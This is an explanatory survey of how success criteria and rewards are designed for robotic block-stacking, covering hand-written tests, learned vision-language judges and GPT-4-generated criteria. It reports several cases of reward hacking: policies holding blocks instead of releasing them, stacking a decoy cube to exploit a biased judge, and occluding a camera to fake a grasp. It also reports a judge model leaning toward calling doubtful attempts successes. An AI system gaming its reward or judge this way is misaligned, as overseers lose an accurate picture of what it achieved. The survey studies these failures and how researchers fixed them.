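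These measures separate the standing towers well if applied to each joint. A sideways push of 1/80 of one cube's weight at the top topples the precarious tower. The counterbalanced tower withstands up to a tenth of a cube's weight, and a straight tower withstands half, provided the cubes don't slide first. A criterion with a minimum between 1/80 and a tenth would reject the precarious tower and accept the counterbalanced one.

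*LMBuild* measures the structure as a whole, which could be misleading when the blocks are loose. In the staircase, the centre of mass of all three cubes is 4 mm inside the edge of the lowest cube's base. Measured as a single object, the staircase therefore seems able to tilt almost 4 degrees before toppling, although its upper two cubes are already falling.

A reward can combine a yes-or-no stability test with a score for how close the block is to the best position. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) trains models to choose where to place a block on a tower. If *d* is the distance from the best position, the reward is 20*e*^(−*d*²) when the tower stands and 2*e*^(−*d*²) − 2 when it falls. At *d* = 1, that is about 7.4 for a standing tower and −1.3 for a fallen one. Unlike StackCube's reward, this one keeps rising as the block gets closer to the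 best position, even after the placement is stable. But an off-centre counterweight that makes a tower stand would earn little if the formula took the centre as the best position.

Some graded scores measure how much of the tower is finished rather than how stable it is. The tower task in *HexaShell* (2026) gives a robot a score of 10 for the lower layer, 30 once the middle board is on, and 100 for a complete tower with every layer centred and both arms back at their starting positions. In one attempt, the robot had stacked all eight pieces and returned both arms, but the program didn't register a success. The agent controlling the robot then took the top of the tower apart to try another design, and the attempt scored 10.

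## What changes when a camera or a language model judges the stack?

A simulator can supply exact positions and contact flags, but a real robot has only its sensors. Its joint readings give the gripper's position but not the blocks', so a program has to work out where each block is from camera images. DeepMind's RGB-stacking used three cameras and three known colours for this, and still obtained only the objects' centres.

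A simulator provides every object's position, but each new task still needs a rule for which positions count as success. ManiSkill's developers wrote StackCube's rule by hand, which is practical for a few dozen tasks but slow for thousands.

Researchers have tried two ways to avoid writing the success criterion by hand. One is to have a neural network score images or video of the attempt, which gives up the exact measurements. The other is to have a language model write the criterion as code, which keeps the exact measurements but may measure the wrong thing.

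### Rewards drawn by hand

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, taught a real arm to stack a green object on a red one without a written criterion. People watched recordings of 1,201 stacking episodes and drew a curve for each, showing how close the robot was to finishing at each moment. The top band of the scale meant the stack was complete. A neural network learned to predict these values as rewards from camera images and arm readings.

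Annotators agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better, but not on the overall scale, so the network learned mainly from comparisons. If an annotator's curve was more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another, the network's output had to be at least 0.1 higher. Another penalty pushed the output above 0.9 for moments annotators had marked as successful, and below 0.7 for the rest.

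The network then assigned rewards to about 193 hours of stored recordings, and the policy learned from those recordings without practising on the robot. Early policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", undesired behaviours that the network rewarded highly. The paper doesn't describe what these looked like in stacking. To remove a delusion, an annotator drew new curves for some episodes that contained it, and the researchers retrained both the network and the policy. They usually repeated this two or three times.

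The final policy stacked basic blocks in 60% of attempts, and harder or unfamiliar objects in 40%. Each figure comes from only ten starting positions, but a human operator judged the results, so the network's scoring errors don't affect them. The network had no memory and scored each moment separately, so it couldn't directly check that a block was still, and it could have scored a falling block as a finished stack.

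### What one camera cannot show

A single image shows the direction from the camera to a block, but not the distance. If the block moves along the line of sight, it stays in the same place in the image and only its apparent size changes.

Suppose a camera is 60 cm in front of a green 4 cm cube, at the height where the centre of a stacked red cube would be. The gripper holds the red cube at the right height but 6 cm too far back. No part of the red cube is above the green one, yet in the image it appears in the right place and only about 9% smaller than it should.

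Raising the camera by 40 cm changes which bad placements look right, but some still do. A red cube held 6 cm too close to the camera and 4 cm too high now lines up with the stacked position, though it looks about 11% larger than a stacked cube. A red cube lying on the table 6 cm behind the green one also lines up, but the green cube hides part of it and the green cube's top face stays visible, which would not happen in a real stack. From directly overhead, a cube held in the air above the green one looks stacked except for its size.

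A program that knows the cube's true size could detect these differences, but that is harder when the objects vary. A second camera at the side would show the 6 cm gap clearly, but the program would have to use that view. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a case in which a program didn't use its extra views. The researchers gave three views of a robot packing food to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. In one view, some grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers. The other two showed them on the table, but the model still classed the attempt as a success.

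A policy can also learn to exploit this weakness during training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment where people watched a robot from a single viewpoint and judged whether it was holding an object. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. That was a grasping task, and none of these works reports a stacking policy that learned to hold a block in front of or behind its target.

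### How often general-purpose judges are wrong

The network that Cabi and colleagues trained could judge only the task it had learned. Newer reward models take a written instruction and a video, so one model can judge many tasks.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 22 models could score 2,831 robot episodes from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 points.

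The researchers then trained a real arm to put a toy monkey on a towel, using different judges to supply the reward. The arm succeeded in 5% of attempts before this training. Success rose to 75% with a person judging, 50% with RoboReward 8B, and only 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be due to chance, but the gap between the two models is probably real.

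In other tests, the judge decides only whether the attempt succeeded. These tests usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes the judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on about 52,600 episodes and tested it on a familiar type of robot and on robots and laboratories absent from its robot-specific training.

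| Judge | Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | Familiar type of robot, 268 attempts | 95.2% |
| RoboJev | New robots and laboratories, 459 attempts | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench average, best of 13 models | 77% |
| RoboReward 8B | FailBench average | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FailBench's contact-rich assembly tasks, best of 13 models | 60% |

None of these figures is for stacking alone. The closest are the scores on a part of FailBench that covers twelve kinds of tabletop task, including stacking, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and Gemma-4-31B-it scored 78%. The low score for assembly is also relevant, because success in assembly depends on whether parts really touch or fit. The judge of a stack has to decide something similar when a finger is beside the upper block and may be holding it up.

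A model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. RoboReward 8B led its own benchmark, but on FailBench it did worse than the general-purpose model it was trained from. RoboJev's extra training helped on the familiar robot but not on the new ones, where the original model scored 79.4%.

A judge that correctly classifies 78% of good stacks and 78% of bad ones can still accept more failures than good stacks early in training, when few attempts succeed. If one attempt in ten is good, about 72% of those it accepts are failures. The classifier that predicted collapses has the same weakness.

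The errors may also favour the policy. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma-4-31B-it's reasoning and found that it tended to treat doubtful attempts as successes. On a failed stack, the reasoning ended: "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." They read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so this is only an impression. If it is right, the placements that are hardest to see are the most likely to be rewarded wrongly.

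More images help the judge tell success from failure. Chen measured how often the judge gave a random success a higher score than a random failure. On the new robots, this fell from 89% with ten frames and the available extra views to 78% with only the final frame. But some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. A person who labelled 200 videos from public datasets could not decide whether 65 of them showed a success. Chen left those out of the accuracy figures, so RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on the other 135 doesn't measure how well it judges videos that a person was unsure about.

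### A policy that learned to stack the wrong cube

An image-based judge can also reward a stable stack of the wrong objects. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot was told to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimated the probability of success from eight frames of the attempt.

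In one of the three cube arrangements tested, training with the learned reward raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. Training with the simulator's own success test eliminated these wrong stacks, so the fault was in the learned reward. This observed exploit concerned which cube was stacked, not whether the stack was stable or the gripper had released the cube. A criterion written for a simulator identifies each cube by name, so it would have rejected the decoy however well it was stacked.

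Robometer generally scored a stack higher when the cube came from one particular starting position of the two, regardless of which cube it was. When a near-red decoy started there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Before training, the policy chose a cube by position and stacked each cube about equally often.

Luo and colleagues use a standard formula to explain the effect of training. Suppose training maximises the reward *r* minus a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the initial policy. The best policy then multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to *e*^(*r*/β). If every wrong stack scored 0.67 and every correct one 0.55, the ratio of wrong to correct stacks would grow by a factor of *e*^(0.12/β). That is about 3.3 when β = 0.1 and 11 when β = 0.05, so a small bias in the judge's scores can have a large effect on the policy.

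This suggests running the initial policy before training, having a person or the simulator label the results, and comparing the average scores of wrong and correct stacks. This comparison correctly predicted the outcome in all three arrangements. It needs at most a few hundred labelled attempts, while one training run used 5,040.

To fix this, the researchers had the program put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position after each attempt, then render the images again and score those instead. A stacked decoy then appeared never to have moved, and its average score fell to 0.01. Policies trained with this reward made no wrong stacks, and correct stacks rose from 19% to 82% of attempts. But the method requires a simulator that can move objects back, and it doesn't check whether the correct cube is secure or still in the gripper.

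### When a language model writes the criterion

A language model can write code that uses the simulator's exact positions, so camera angles no longer matter. *Text2Reward* (2023) presents a system that turns a written goal into a shaped reward. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks from ManiSkill2 (an earlier version of ManiSkill) and Meta-World, policies trained with the generated rewards succeeded as often and learned as fast as those trained with experts' rewards, or did better. This measures how useful the rewards were, not how often a generated success criterion was correct.

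In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) present ARCHIE, a system in which GPT-4 writes the success criterion and the conditions for ending a failed attempt, as well as the reward. This removes a safeguard, because a separate success test can expose a bad reward by showing that the policy's success rate is low. If the success test itself is wrong, the success rate will be wrong too.

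In ARCHIE's stacking task, the arm starts with a blue cube in its gripper and has to put it on a red one. The main part of the criterion GPT-4 generated is `xy_distance < 0.005 and height_diff <= 0.0255`, with distances in metres. The red cube must also be within 5 mm horizontally of its starting position. GPT-4 took these limits from the researchers' task description.

The height limit fits cubes about 2.5 cm wide. For that size, the criterion treats the doubtful placements as follows:

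- **Adjacent:** the centres of two cubes side by side are at least 25 mm apart horizontally, so the placement fails.
- **Precarious:** the tipping limit is 12.5 mm and the alignment tolerance only 5 mm, so a cube near the edge fails.
- **Leaning:** a cube resting on one bottom edge fails if it tilts by more than about 2.3 degrees, because tilting raises its centre.
- **Held:** a cube in the gripper passes, even if it is 0.5 mm above the red cube and not touching it.

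The height test has no lower limit, but this does little harm here because two upright cubes of this size would overlap if their centres were within 5 mm of each other horizontally and much less than 25 mm apart vertically.

The missing release check matters more. The attempt ends in failure if either finger loses contact with the blue cube and in success as soon as the position is right, so the policy never has to let go. The reward is also higher for holding on. The reward for success is 10,000 times the sum of the positive reward terms, or 10,000 if that sum is zero. Each finger touching the cube adds 1 to the sum, so the reward is 20,000 with both fingers on the cube and 10,000 with neither.

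GPT-4 followed the description it was given here, which required keeping the fingers on the cube. The cube is close to the centre and almost touching the cube below, so it would probably stay in place if the gripper then opened cleanly. But a finger could drag it sideways during release, and this criterion would not detect that.

Other parts of the published code don't match the descriptions. Under the stacking description, an attempt fails if the red cube moves 5 mm or more, but the generated failure test omits this condition. An attempt can therefore continue after the cube moves, but it can't pass while the cube is out of place, because the success test checks the cube's position.

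A task in which the robot lowers a vial into a centrifuge has a more serious mistake. The printed code reverses the failure condition, so a vial passes only if it is low enough and the attempt has failed. The code therefore rejects a vial held correctly in the centrifuge and accepts one dropped on the table. The training program may have used a corrected version.

Turcato and colleagues print the code for ten tasks but do not report how often the generated criteria were wrong or whether anyone checked them independently. They ran some of the trained policies on a real robot, which shows that those policies could do something useful, but not that the criteria would reject bad placements. People were also more involved than the word "autonomous" suggests, since they supplied the thresholds and may have edited two lines of the stacking reward that carry the comment "manual". Running each criterion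 on a few placements with known answers would have exposed the reversed vial test.

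## What do stricter criteria cost in learning, and how has the cost been lowered?

A stricter success criterion rejects more bad placements but makes the first success harder to reach. Under a sparse reward, the robot has to reach that first success by chance before it can start to improve.

### How quickly chance successes disappear

Suppose an untrained arm lifts a cube to the right height and releases it near the target once in every 1,000 attempts, and these releases are spread evenly over a disc of 5 cm radius around the lower cube's centre. The share that falls within an alignment tolerance of *r* cm is *r*²/25. With a 3 cm tolerance, 36% of the releases count as successes, and the first success comes after about 2,800 attempts on average. With a 1 cm tolerance, only 4% count, and the average rises to 25,000 attempts.

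Each further condition cuts the share again. If the gripper comes away cleanly in half of these releases and the cube then stays put in half of those, the 36% drops to 9% and the 4% drops to 1%.

That multiplication treats the conditions as independent, but a well-centred cube is more likely to stay up. With two 4 cm cubes, the upper one stays up if its centre is above the lower one's 16 cm² top face, which covers 20% of the disc. The table combines this stability condition with the tolerance.

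| Alignment tolerance | Releases within the tolerance | Releases within the tolerance that also stay up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 100% | 20% |
| 3 cm | 36% | 20% |
| 2 cm | 16% | 16% |
| 1 cm | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 cm | 1% | 1% |

If the criterion already requires the cube to stand, tightening the tolerance from 5 cm to 3 cm eliminates no chance successes, and tightening it to 2 cm eliminates only about a fifth. Going from 2 cm to 1 cm eliminates three quarters of the rest. A designer can therefore tighten the tolerance to the tipping limit with little loss of chance successes, but going further causes a large loss.

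A strict tolerance also hinders learning less as the policy improves. It can accept so few early placements that the policy has almost nothing to learn from, yet work well later in training. If placing errors along each axis follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of placements within a tolerance *r* is 1 − *e*^(−*r*²/2σ²). A 1 cm tolerance therefore accepts about 5% of placements when σ is 3 cm, 39% when σ is 1 cm and 86% when σ is 0.5 cm.

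### Few direct measurements

None of the stacking studies described here directly measured how much stricter criteria hinder learning. To do that, researchers would have to train the same robot several times, change only the tolerance, the release rule or the required duration, and judge all the policies by the same test. Lampe and colleagues introduced a stricter release rule along with new force limits, more data and a different training method, so the rule's effect can't be isolated from their 96% result.

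The closest experiment used a task other than stacking. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) trained a simulated arm to carry an object to a point in mid-air and then hold everything still. Their training reward included a stage for bringing the object within 2.5 cm of the goal. Widening that limit to 5 or 10 cm did not significantly change how efficiently the policies learned. However, the final success criterion stayed the same, so the result shows only that an intermediate stage can be loose.

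In another comparison, the full reward had separate stages for approaching the object, moving it to the goal and coming to rest. When Mu and colleagues reduced these to two, policies learned slightly better if coming to rest kept its own stage than if approaching did. Mu and colleagues suggest that stopping abruptly is harder to learn without a dedicated stage. This is weak evidence that a stillness check makes learning harder, since the gap was small and the task did not involve releasing the object.

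Experiments on reaching, where the arm only has to bring its hand to a given point, provide indirect evidence about tolerances. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes training with several accuracy requirements, the strictest of which was 0.02. Progress on the looser requirements was faster at first but levelled off after about 150,000 steps, while the policy was still improving on the strictest one. The strict tolerance therefore delayed learning in this task but did not prevent it.

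Errors may be harder to correct in stacking than in reaching. A hand that stops 3 cm from its target can move closer, but a cube released 3 cm off centre falls to the table, and the arm has to find and grasp it again.

### Two benchmarks with demanding criteria

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) scores construction tasks by the fraction of a target shape's volume that the blocks fill. The robot has three fingers and no gripper, and it has 20 seconds to build a two-block tower.

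This score combines position and orientation. Suppose the blocks are 6.5 cm cubes and the lower one is exactly in place. If the upper cube is off centre by *x* cm along one axis, the score is 1 − *x*/13. A tower at the tipping limit, with *x* = 3.25, still scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.9 would allow an offset of 1.3 cm, and a threshold of 0.95 only 0.65 cm. The stricter threshold would also wrongly reject a centred upper cube turned by 45 degrees about the vertical, which scores 0.91. Neither threshold would reject a cube that the fingers were holding in place.

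Ahmed and colleagues tried four tasks with only a sparse reward and saw no success on any of them. They then added a hand-written shaped reward and trained three standard learning algorithms. With enough practice, the algorithms solved the one-block tasks, but none learned to stack two blocks. The stacking scores stayed below 0.5, which Ahmed and colleagues take to mean that the robot had learned only to push the lower block into place.

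The poor results can't be attributed to the strict score alone. Lifting a block by squeezing it between separate fingers is harder than closing a gripper on it, and the experiment did not include an easier criterion for comparison. The results also date from 2020 and come from general-purpose algorithms.

*BuilderBench* shows that the difficulty remained in 2025. In its reinforcement-learning tests, a floating gripper has to bring each 4 cm cube within 2 cm of a target position. The program matches cubes to targets to minimize the total distance, so any cube may fill any place, and a four-cube tower can succeed in 24 different orders. This matching keeps good towers from being rejected for the order of their cubes, without allowing worse placements.

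One of the six algorithms compared could learn to stack two blocks in about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Success fell to zero for all six as the tasks involved more cubes and more complex structures, even though no task used more than four cubes.

The shaped reward may be partly responsible. It gives each cube 1 − tanh *x*, where *x* is the distance to its target. If *x* is in metres, as positions are elsewhere in the benchmark, moving a cube from the table beside a finished base to its place on top raises the reward by only 0.06, out of a maximum of 2 for two cubes. The policy would then gain little reward for the last and most difficult movement, as it would under the flattest formula that fits robosuite's alignment reward.

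Language models did much better on the simple structures, because they could issue a single command to pick up a cube and place it at given coordinates. Agents that kept notes on their earlier attempts averaged over 90% on the easy tasks, but the best of them solved only two of the 27 hard ones. *BuilderBench* reports that the agents' main weakness was exploration, as they seldom tried a different approach when the obvious one failed. They also made poor plans, such as placing a block where there was already one, and rarely used fine movements such as nudging. The models were GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

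One of the hard tasks discourages the robot from holding a cube in place, even though it doesn't check for release. The structure has an overhanging cube that a robot might hold in position, so the designers specified a second cube elsewhere. The gripper can hold only one of them, so the other has to stay up by itself.

### Demonstrations and a reward for each block

Before 2020, researchers had tried several ways to shorten the wait for the first success. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) gave the robot examples to copy. A person in virtual reality steered a simulated arm through 100 demonstrations of stacking six 5 cm blocks. During training, the program pushed the policy toward a demonstrated movement only when it estimated that movement to be better than the policy's own choice, so the demonstrations didn't hold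 the policy back once it had found something better.

Every block had to be within 5 cm of its target at the end of the attempt. This tolerance is loose, at twice the tipping limit. The task was hard because of the number of blocks that had to meet it at the same time.

Nair and colleagues compared a reward given only for the completed tower with one that increased with each block in place. Both used the same success criterion, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of withholding reward until every condition is met at once. With four blocks, the policy's success rate was 91% with the per-block reward and 1% with the tower-only reward. These figures are medians of two training runs, but the gap is very large.

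They also started some attempts partway through a demonstration, with part of the tower already standing. This raised the 1% success rate to 54%, and the rate with six blocks from 4% to 32%, although there was only one training run for six blocks. With three blocks, it lowered the success rate from 99% to 89%.

The demonstrations and the changed starting points leave the success criterion unchanged and add no reward for the policy to exploit. The reward for each block, however, can be exploited. When the policy was not also trained to imitate the demonstrations, it learned to place one more block and then stop, because another attempt might knock over blocks that were already earning reward.

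A robot can collect more reward by stopping than by trying to add another block. Suppose *k* blocks are in place, including the base, and each gives a reward of 1 per step. If the robot adds a block successfully, the reward rises to *k* + 1. If the tower collapses, only the base still counts, and the reward falls to 1. Ignoring any rebuilding, trying to add the block raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above (*k* − 1)/*k*. This threshold rises with the height of the tower, from 50% for the third block to 67% for the fourth and 80% for the sixth.

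Releasing a block without knocking down the tower also seems to be difficult. Nair and colleagues rejected more than half of the recorded demonstrations because the person had knocked down the tower when letting go.

### Doing without demonstrations

Lanier, McAleer and Baldi (2019), in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay*, tackled a similar task without human examples. They built on hindsight experience replay, which turns failed attempts into examples of success at a different task. If a block comes to rest in the wrong place, the program stores a second copy of the attempt with that place as the goal.

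This does not help much with towers, because an untrained robot almost never builds anything like one, whatever the goal. Lanier and colleagues therefore changed each block's goal separately. An attempt that moved one block and left another untouched could become an example in which the first block had reached its goal and the second had not.

They also had the robot practice progressively harder tasks, first moving blocks to random positions, then finishing partly built towers, then building the whole tower. They added a curiosity reward, which was higher when the result of a movement differed from a neural network's prediction. A policy could exploit this reward by making surprising movements forever, so they trained separate policies. Some explored, and the one they tested learned only from the reward for the task.

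| Blocks | Reward for the whole tower only | Reward for each block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 79% |

The choice of reward hardly mattered with three blocks, but with four it determined whether the agent learned at all. A demanding criterion can therefore have little visible effect on learning until one more condition makes chance successes practically impossible.

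When the easier tasks were removed, the policy failed even with two blocks. Without the curiosity reward, it reached 94% with three blocks if each block earned a reward, but 0% if only the whole tower did. The whole-tower reward was sometimes easier to learn from, though. When the program used ordinary hindsight instead of changing goals block by block, the policy learned to stack two blocks with the whole-tower reward but failed with the per-block one.

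The success criterion depended only on the blocks' positions, so it did not require the robot to let go of the last block. The reward encouraged release by giving an extra point for moving the gripper away once that block was in place.

### Growing the tower, and a robot that would not let go

In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jabri and colleagues, 2019), the robot received a reward of 1 for each 5 cm block within 5 cm of its target. This gave it no reason to let go of the blocks and move away, and it learned to hold the top two in its gripper instead of placing them.

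This exploit was observed in practice, and it uses a loophole found in many of the criteria described earlier, including Popov and colleagues' Lego test. The test for a successful attempt also considered only the blocks' final positions, so a tower could pass while the gripper was holding its top two blocks.

Li and colleagues responded by adding a penalty of 1 for each step the robot didn't move its hand away. Before the change, letting go could never increase the reward. Afterwards, if the robot was holding the top two blocks of a finished tower, letting go earned 1 more per step than holding on if the tower stood, and 1 less if the top two blocks fell. Letting go therefore increased the expected reward if the tower stood more than half the time.

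As printed, the penalty would punish the robot for moving its hand more than 10 cm away from a finished tower. The training program presumably penalized it for staying within that distance instead. The success criterion still didn't require the robot to release the block, so the penalty discouraged the exploit without making it count as a failure.

Li and colleagues' main contribution was a way to reuse what the robot had learned on shorter towers. The robot first moved one block, then two, and then built towers of two to six blocks, moving on when it had mastered the previous height. They used a graph neural network, which applies the same calculation to every block, passes information between the blocks, and learns which ones matter at each moment. An ordinary neural network could not use this training sequence because every added block changed the form of its input.

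Li and colleagues' policy stacked six blocks in 75% of attempts after 30 million steps. Nair and colleagues' system had reached 32% after 2.3 billion steps, about 77 times as many. For four blocks, the success rates were almost equal at 93% and 91%, but Li and colleagues' policy needed 23 million steps, while Nair and colleagues' system needed 850 million.

Both the graph network and the sequence were necessary. The network failed when training started with six blocks, and also when each attempt used a random number of blocks from one to six. The hardest step in the sequence was going from one block to two, and most later additions caused only a brief drop in performance.

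Growing the tower leaves the final criterion unchanged and adds no reward, so it avoids the per-block reward that the robot exploited. Its success doesn't guarantee that it would work with stricter tests. BuilderBench later tested six algorithms, including a graph network with a similar attention mechanism, and that network's performance also fell to zero as the tasks grew harder. BuilderBench's tolerance was half the width of a cube, while Li and colleagues allowed a full width, but the tasks and training differed in too many other ways to tell how much the tolerance mattered.

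### Practising other tasks

A robot can also learn useful movements by practising tasks that are easier to complete by chance. *Learning by Playing* introduced Scheduled Auxiliary Control, which records several rewards for every movement. These rewards can all be sparse. One is for the main task, such as stacking, and the others are for simple changes in what the robot senses.

Each reward has its own policy. *A Concise Introduction to Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2022) explains that a scheduler, which also learns, chooses the order in which these policies control the robot. The arm might practise moving an object and then switch to stacking, so the stacking policy starts from situations it would rarely reach alone. Each policy can also learn from what the arm does under the other policies.

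The arrangement limits the damage from a bad auxiliary reward. If hovering earns an auxiliary reward, only the policy for that auxiliary task is trained to hover. The stacking policy gains nothing by hovering, because its own reward still depends on the original criterion. A bad auxiliary task can still waste practice time.

The researchers used the same auxiliary rewards for several stacking and tidying tasks in simulation, and also trained a real robot from scratch. In the later work by Lampe and colleagues described above, learning several related tasks together also worked better than learning only from the reward for stacking and leaving.

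### Charging for lost progress

In a long task, one movement can undo many earlier ones. *Good Robot!* (2019) calls this progress reversal and describes a training framework meant to prevent it. One component, Situation Removal, made these reversals much less frequent, and adding a measure of progress to the reward made the robot more efficient.

*Learning Multi-step Robotic Manipulation Policies from Visual Observation of Scene* reported a similar result three years later, in 2022. A reward based on task progress raised success at block stacking by more than 25%. The benefit was smaller on a shorter task, probably because there was less progress to lose.

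Penalizing a collapse makes the timid policy that Nair and colleagues observed more attractive. With three blocks in place, adding a fourth was worthwhile only with at least a 67% chance of success. If a collapse also carried a penalty equivalent to losing another 2 points on every remaining step, the required chance would rise to 80%. Such a penalty is safest when the robot also has a strong incentive to finish.

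If the robot earns a point whenever the tower grows but loses nothing when it shrinks, it can keep earning points by repeatedly removing the top block and putting it back. Subtracting as much for each loss as the robot earned for the matching gain prevents this. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the general rule in 1999, and Mu and colleagues cite their work as background. If Φ measures progress, the added reward for a step is γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where γ is the factor by which the training program discounts future rewards. When γ is 1, the added rewards over an attempt sum to the final progress minus the initial progress, so taking a tower apart and rebuilding it earns nothing extra. A reward of this form speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

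### Tightening the tolerance during training

A strict tolerance hinders an untrained policy much more than a practised one, so training can start with a loose tolerance and tighten it. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) tightened the tolerance for reaching along a fixed curve. The earlier work on reaching instead adjusted the mixture of tolerances to the policy's progress. It concentrated on loose tolerances for about the first 150,000 steps and ended almost entirely on the strictest. The resulting policy improved faster at the start than one trained with randomly chosen tolerances, was more accurate at the end and varied less.

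Changing the tolerance also changes the task. A hand 3 cm from its target might earn a reward at one point in training and nothing later for the same movement. The policy's estimates of future reward then become out of date, a problem noted in the 2020 paper. Giving the policy the current tolerance as an input would be one way to let it tell the two cases apart.

Gravity limits how much a looser distance tolerance can help a policy learn to stack. With 4 cm cubes, the upper cube can't stay up by itself if its centre is more than 2.8 cm from the lower one's. If the criterion requires a standing cube, starting with a 5 cm tolerance therefore produces no more chance successes than starting with 2.8 cm. If it doesn't, the extra successes are cubes that are falling or being supported, and the policy may learn to drop or hold cubes instead of stacking them. By the earlier calculation, a policy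 that starts with a 2.8 cm tolerance, later tightened to 1 cm, would succeed about five times as often early in training as one that starts at 1 cm. That is a useful gain, but smaller than the 25-fold gain suggested by the areas of the 5 cm and 1 cm circles.

Starting with a loose tolerance preserves the final criterion only if training reaches the strict tolerance and continues there long enough to remove habits learned under the loose one. In RGB-stacking, Lee and colleagues instead set a tighter tolerance in the training reward (3 cm) than in the simulated evaluation (5 cm), which leaves a margin for error at the test.

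### Learning the shaped reward

DrS replaces most of the hand-written shaped reward with a reward learned from yes-or-no signals. For a pick-and-place task, the signals are whether the gripper has grasped the object, whether the object is near its goal, and whether everything is still.

The program trains a small neural network for each stage to distinguish attempts that got beyond it from attempts that did not. If the robot is in stage *k*, its reward is

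*R* = *k* + ⅓ tanh(*D*ₖ)

where *D*ₖ is the output of that stage's network. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the learned part can add or subtract at most a third of a point. Even the best state in one stage therefore earns less than the worst state in the next.

Mu and colleagues trained rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new policies on other objects. The pick-and-place reward came from 74 objects and worked on 1,600 new ones. In two of the three task families, policies trained with these rewards did about as well as policies trained with expert-written rewards. Using only the stage number as the reward, without the learned part, gave limited success in the same amount of training. The learned reward also failed when there was only one stage.

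DrS greatly reduces the work of writing rewards. An expert's reward for opening a cabinet door took over 100 lines of code, while DrS needed two yes-or-no tests. The original success criterion still decides whether an attempt succeeds. However, the learned reward stays fixed after training, so a new policy might find states that the networks rate too highly. The limit of a third of a point keeps such a mistake from outweighing the reward for completing a stage.

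The tests did not include stacking, where the stages might encourage hovering even if the details of the reward are learned. Suppose a designer used one stage for grasping, one for alignment and a final one for a released, standing cube. Holding the aligned cube could earn up to 2.33 per step and a finished stack 3, while a fallen cube could earn up to 0.33. Letting go would then be better only if the cube stood at least 75% of the time, the same figure as for RGB-stacking's staged reward.

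The door experiments also show that a robot can easily learn to meet a lax criterion. Mu and colleagues left out single-door cabinets because the robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, which it learned easily from a sparse reward alone. A good result with a sparse reward may therefore mean only that the task has a shortcut.

### Starting with a policy that sometimes succeeds

Some newer work avoids the long wait by applying reinforcement learning to a policy that can already do part of the task. In two of the 2026 experiments described earlier, Luo and colleagues' robot stacked the correct cube in about one attempt in five before further training, and Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues' arm succeeded in one attempt in twenty. At those rates, the policy earns sparse rewards it can learn from within the first few dozen attempts.

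A better starting policy also makes a stricter criterion practical. If the policy already places cubes with errors of about 1 cm along each axis, a 3 cm tolerance accepts 99% of its placements and a 1 cm tolerance accepts 39%. The 1 cm tolerance still leaves plenty of successes to learn from. It is also more informative, because under the 3 cm tolerance greater precision can barely raise the success rate.
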